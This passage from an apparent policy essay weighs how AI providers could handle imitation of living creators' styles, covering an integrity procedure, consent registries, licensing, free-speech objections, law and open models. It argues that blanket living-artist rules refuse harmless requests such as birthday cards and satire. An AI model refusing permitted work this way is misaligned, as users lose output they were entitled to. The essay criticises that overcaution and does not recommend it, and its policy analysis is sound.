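This is better than a system with no penalty for false complaints, but a delay of ten business days would ruin topical satire. A cartoon about a minister's speech will probably have lost its point after two weeks. For an integrity complaint, a platform could leave a labelled piece up while a person reviews it, and take an unlabelled piece down before the review. The creator would have to explain what the piece makes her appear to support and point to public evidence that she rejects it.

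Large platforms may not be the best judges of such disputes. The State of Brand reports that Representative Yvette Clarke, one of the bill's sponsors, has suggested an independent arbitrator for claims about style. In June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee also advanced a bill that would require platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes of people's voices and faces, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

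### Opt-out lists, registries and licences

The simplest way to let creators decide is an opt-out list like the one OpenAI has for people in pictures. With a list for style, the system would not have to infer a creator's wishes, but each creator could only allow or forbid all imitation. The illustrator could block the fur leaflet only by also blocking the birthday cards. A list also helps only people who know it exists, and they would have to sign up with every provider separately.

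A shared registry deals with some of this. In June 2026 the actress Cate Blanchett launched one at the European Parliament, the Human Consent Registry, where anyone can state for free how AI may use their identity (Stanciuc (2026), in *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*, describes the launch). On the site of the organisation behind it, Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity*, people choose between "allowed", "allowed with terms" and "prohibited". The law firm Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) lists what the underlying standard covers:

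- creative works, such as songs, films and books
- identity, including name, voice and movement
- fictional characters and their distinctive traits
- marks, including logos and trade dress

Style isn't on the list, so the illustrator could register her fox in his scarf but not the wobbly line, unless she managed to present it as trade dress. The standard also isn't legally binding. As heise online's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* points out, its effect depends on whether AI providers and platforms read and respect the signals.

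Hutiri and colleagues illustrate their more detailed opt-in system with a user who asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. The song has no entry in the registry, which counts as a refusal. Grimes's entry allows her voice only with a user's own material, which also rules out the request. The system explains this to the user, who could still upload an original song. Creators can change or revoke their conditions at any time, similar to the French right of withdrawal but without having to compensate anyone.

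A registry of this kind would be very useful for judging degradation. If the illustrator had written "no advertising for fur", the system wouldn't need to search for her opinions. But Hutiri and colleagues would have systems refuse to imitate anybody who hasn't registered, and for style that amounts to a living-artist rule with exceptions for people who register. The integrity procedure would by default allow imitation of creators who haven't registered, treat an entry as evidence of what the creator rejects, and allow criticism whatever the entry contains. It would also inherit problems that Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge in their scheme. Nobody has established how accurately software can check such conditions, and it is unclear who should run the database.

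Licensing would do more about income and consent, which an integrity policy mostly doesn't address. UMSI News quotes a call for licensing routes that authors can opt into or out of. *AI Licensing* (2025), a running list that the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance last updated in October 2026, presents existing licences and collective schemes as evidence of a growing market. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House recommended in March that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law.

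A licence doesn't replace an integrity rule, because the licensor may be a producer or publisher rather than the creator, as Eros would have been for *Raanjhanaa*. Even a creator who signs for herself can't foresee every use, so she would need a clause like Grimes's, which lets her object to particular messages after she has been paid.

### Who judges the harm?

Courts disagree about whose opinion decides whether a use harms a creator, so a provider has to choose an approach. Only the Canadian approach works before anything has been published or anyone has complained. It depends on whether an objection would be reasonable, which a system can at least try to judge from public facts. The French approach relies on the author's word, which the system usually doesn't have, and the English one relies on evidence of harm, which doesn't exist yet.

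But respecting reasonable objections is difficult when a creator's convictions are prejudiced. Suppose a living children's author has publicly campaigned against same-sex marriage, and a fan asks for a story in her manner about a fox cub with two fathers. The story contradicts her position as plainly as the fur leaflet contradicts the illustrator's. Redirecting the fan would put the author's prejudice ahead of a harmless bedtime story, but complying would mean that the system protects only the convictions its provider approves of.

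The best answer is probably a fixed limit: the mere presence of a kind of person in a story or picture should never count as degrading, whatever the creator believes. This limit is similar in spirit to the *Deckmyn* ruling on discriminatory messages, and it would prevent the mistake Jang described, when ChatGPT treated Asian eyes as an insult. But the creator's own values would not always decide the matter, which someone who thinks the right of integrity belongs entirely to the author will find unprincipled. A story written to campaign for same-sex marriage in the author's voice would remain a hard case.

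### Could creators use it to silence critics?

Critics would certainly try to challenge such a policy on free speech grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the NO FAKES bill on voices and faces partly because it believes the law would create another layer of internet censorship (Trendacosta, 2026, *Tell Congress*). Free speech was still part of the debate in late November 2026, when the head of the talent agency CAA urged Congress to pass the bill (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

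The procedure allows criticism even when a creator has objected in advance, but only if the system recognises it as criticism. A clumsy satirist is the most likely to be refused, because his drawing won't be obviously funny. The system can avoid most of that risk by accepting a user's plausible statement that the piece is satire and then labelling it. The fur traders could make the same statement, but their leaflet would carry the words "Not by" and the illustrator's name. They would have to remove that label before printing, and some would. That harm is real, but it seems smaller than the harm of letting a famous author decide who may make fun of her.

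### Are general rules enough?

Most providers already ban hate propaganda, sexual pictures of real people and outright fraud. Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's platform rules includes bans on hateful content directed at protected groups, on abuse and on contributing to violent extremism. A rule about style made no difference to the worst of the eight requests. The procedure adds an outright refusal of its own only when a user insists on passing off a fake as genuine. Otherwise it redirects the request or refuses something that a general rule would have stopped anyway.

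This objection is mostly right about what the procedure forbids. The sexual story and the fur leaflet are the requests where the creator's identity changes the result, and neither would be catastrophic. A provider with no rule about style could reasonably decide that two such cases don't justify the trouble of adopting one, and just tell its model to give some weight to harm to a named living person.

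The objection has much less force against a provider that already has a living-artist rule. That provider refuses birthday cards, school pastiches and satire to stop a small number of uses, the worst of which its general rules already cover. The integrity procedure would appeal to it mainly by allowing uses that the current rule refuses.

### The law doesn't require it

No law obliges a provider to protect a living creator's style from distortion. Giella reports that the Congressional Research Service concluded in November 2026 that American copyright law applies to AI through existing doctrine, without AI-specific legislation. The CREATOR Act wouldn't change much for companies like OpenAI, because under the bill's text the provider of a general-purpose system is liable only if it configured the system to imitate a specific artist and expressly marketed it that way, though Futurism reports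 that artists could sue AI platforms that allow imitation.

Providers restrict many lawful uses, so the lack of a legal duty is by itself a weak argument against adopting an integrity policy. The bigger obstacle is that, while authors are suing over training data, company lawyers will probably prefer a rule that blocks all imitations of named creators to one that allows harmless ones. OpenAI seems to have moved toward such a blanket rule in July 2026. A provider that adopted the integrity procedure would accept some legal risk for the sake of its users, at least until courts settle the training cases.

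### Open models

People who can't get what they want from ChatGPT can run a model themselves, where nobody redirects them and nothing adds a label. How many would do so is hard to know. One writer whose prompts stopped working complained on Reddit, in a post quoted by The Next Web, that the prompts had been very specific and had given exactly what was wanted. Somebody like that has a good reason to look for another tool and no wish to harm anyone. Hobbyists can also add styles that a model lacks, as the add-on for Greg Rutkowski's style showed.

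This argument is stronger against a living-artist rule than against the integrity procedure, which would give the Reddit user the text. The procedure turns away fewer people. It can't stop a committed harasser, but it can restore some of the effort that once slowed Andersen's harassers.

Providers can't control the add-ons themselves. The CREATOR Act would make it unlawful to develop a tool for imitating particular artists and expressly market it for commercial distribution as having that ability. A hobbyist who gives one away might well escape that provision, and so would a tool for imitating a novelist, because the bill covers only still images.
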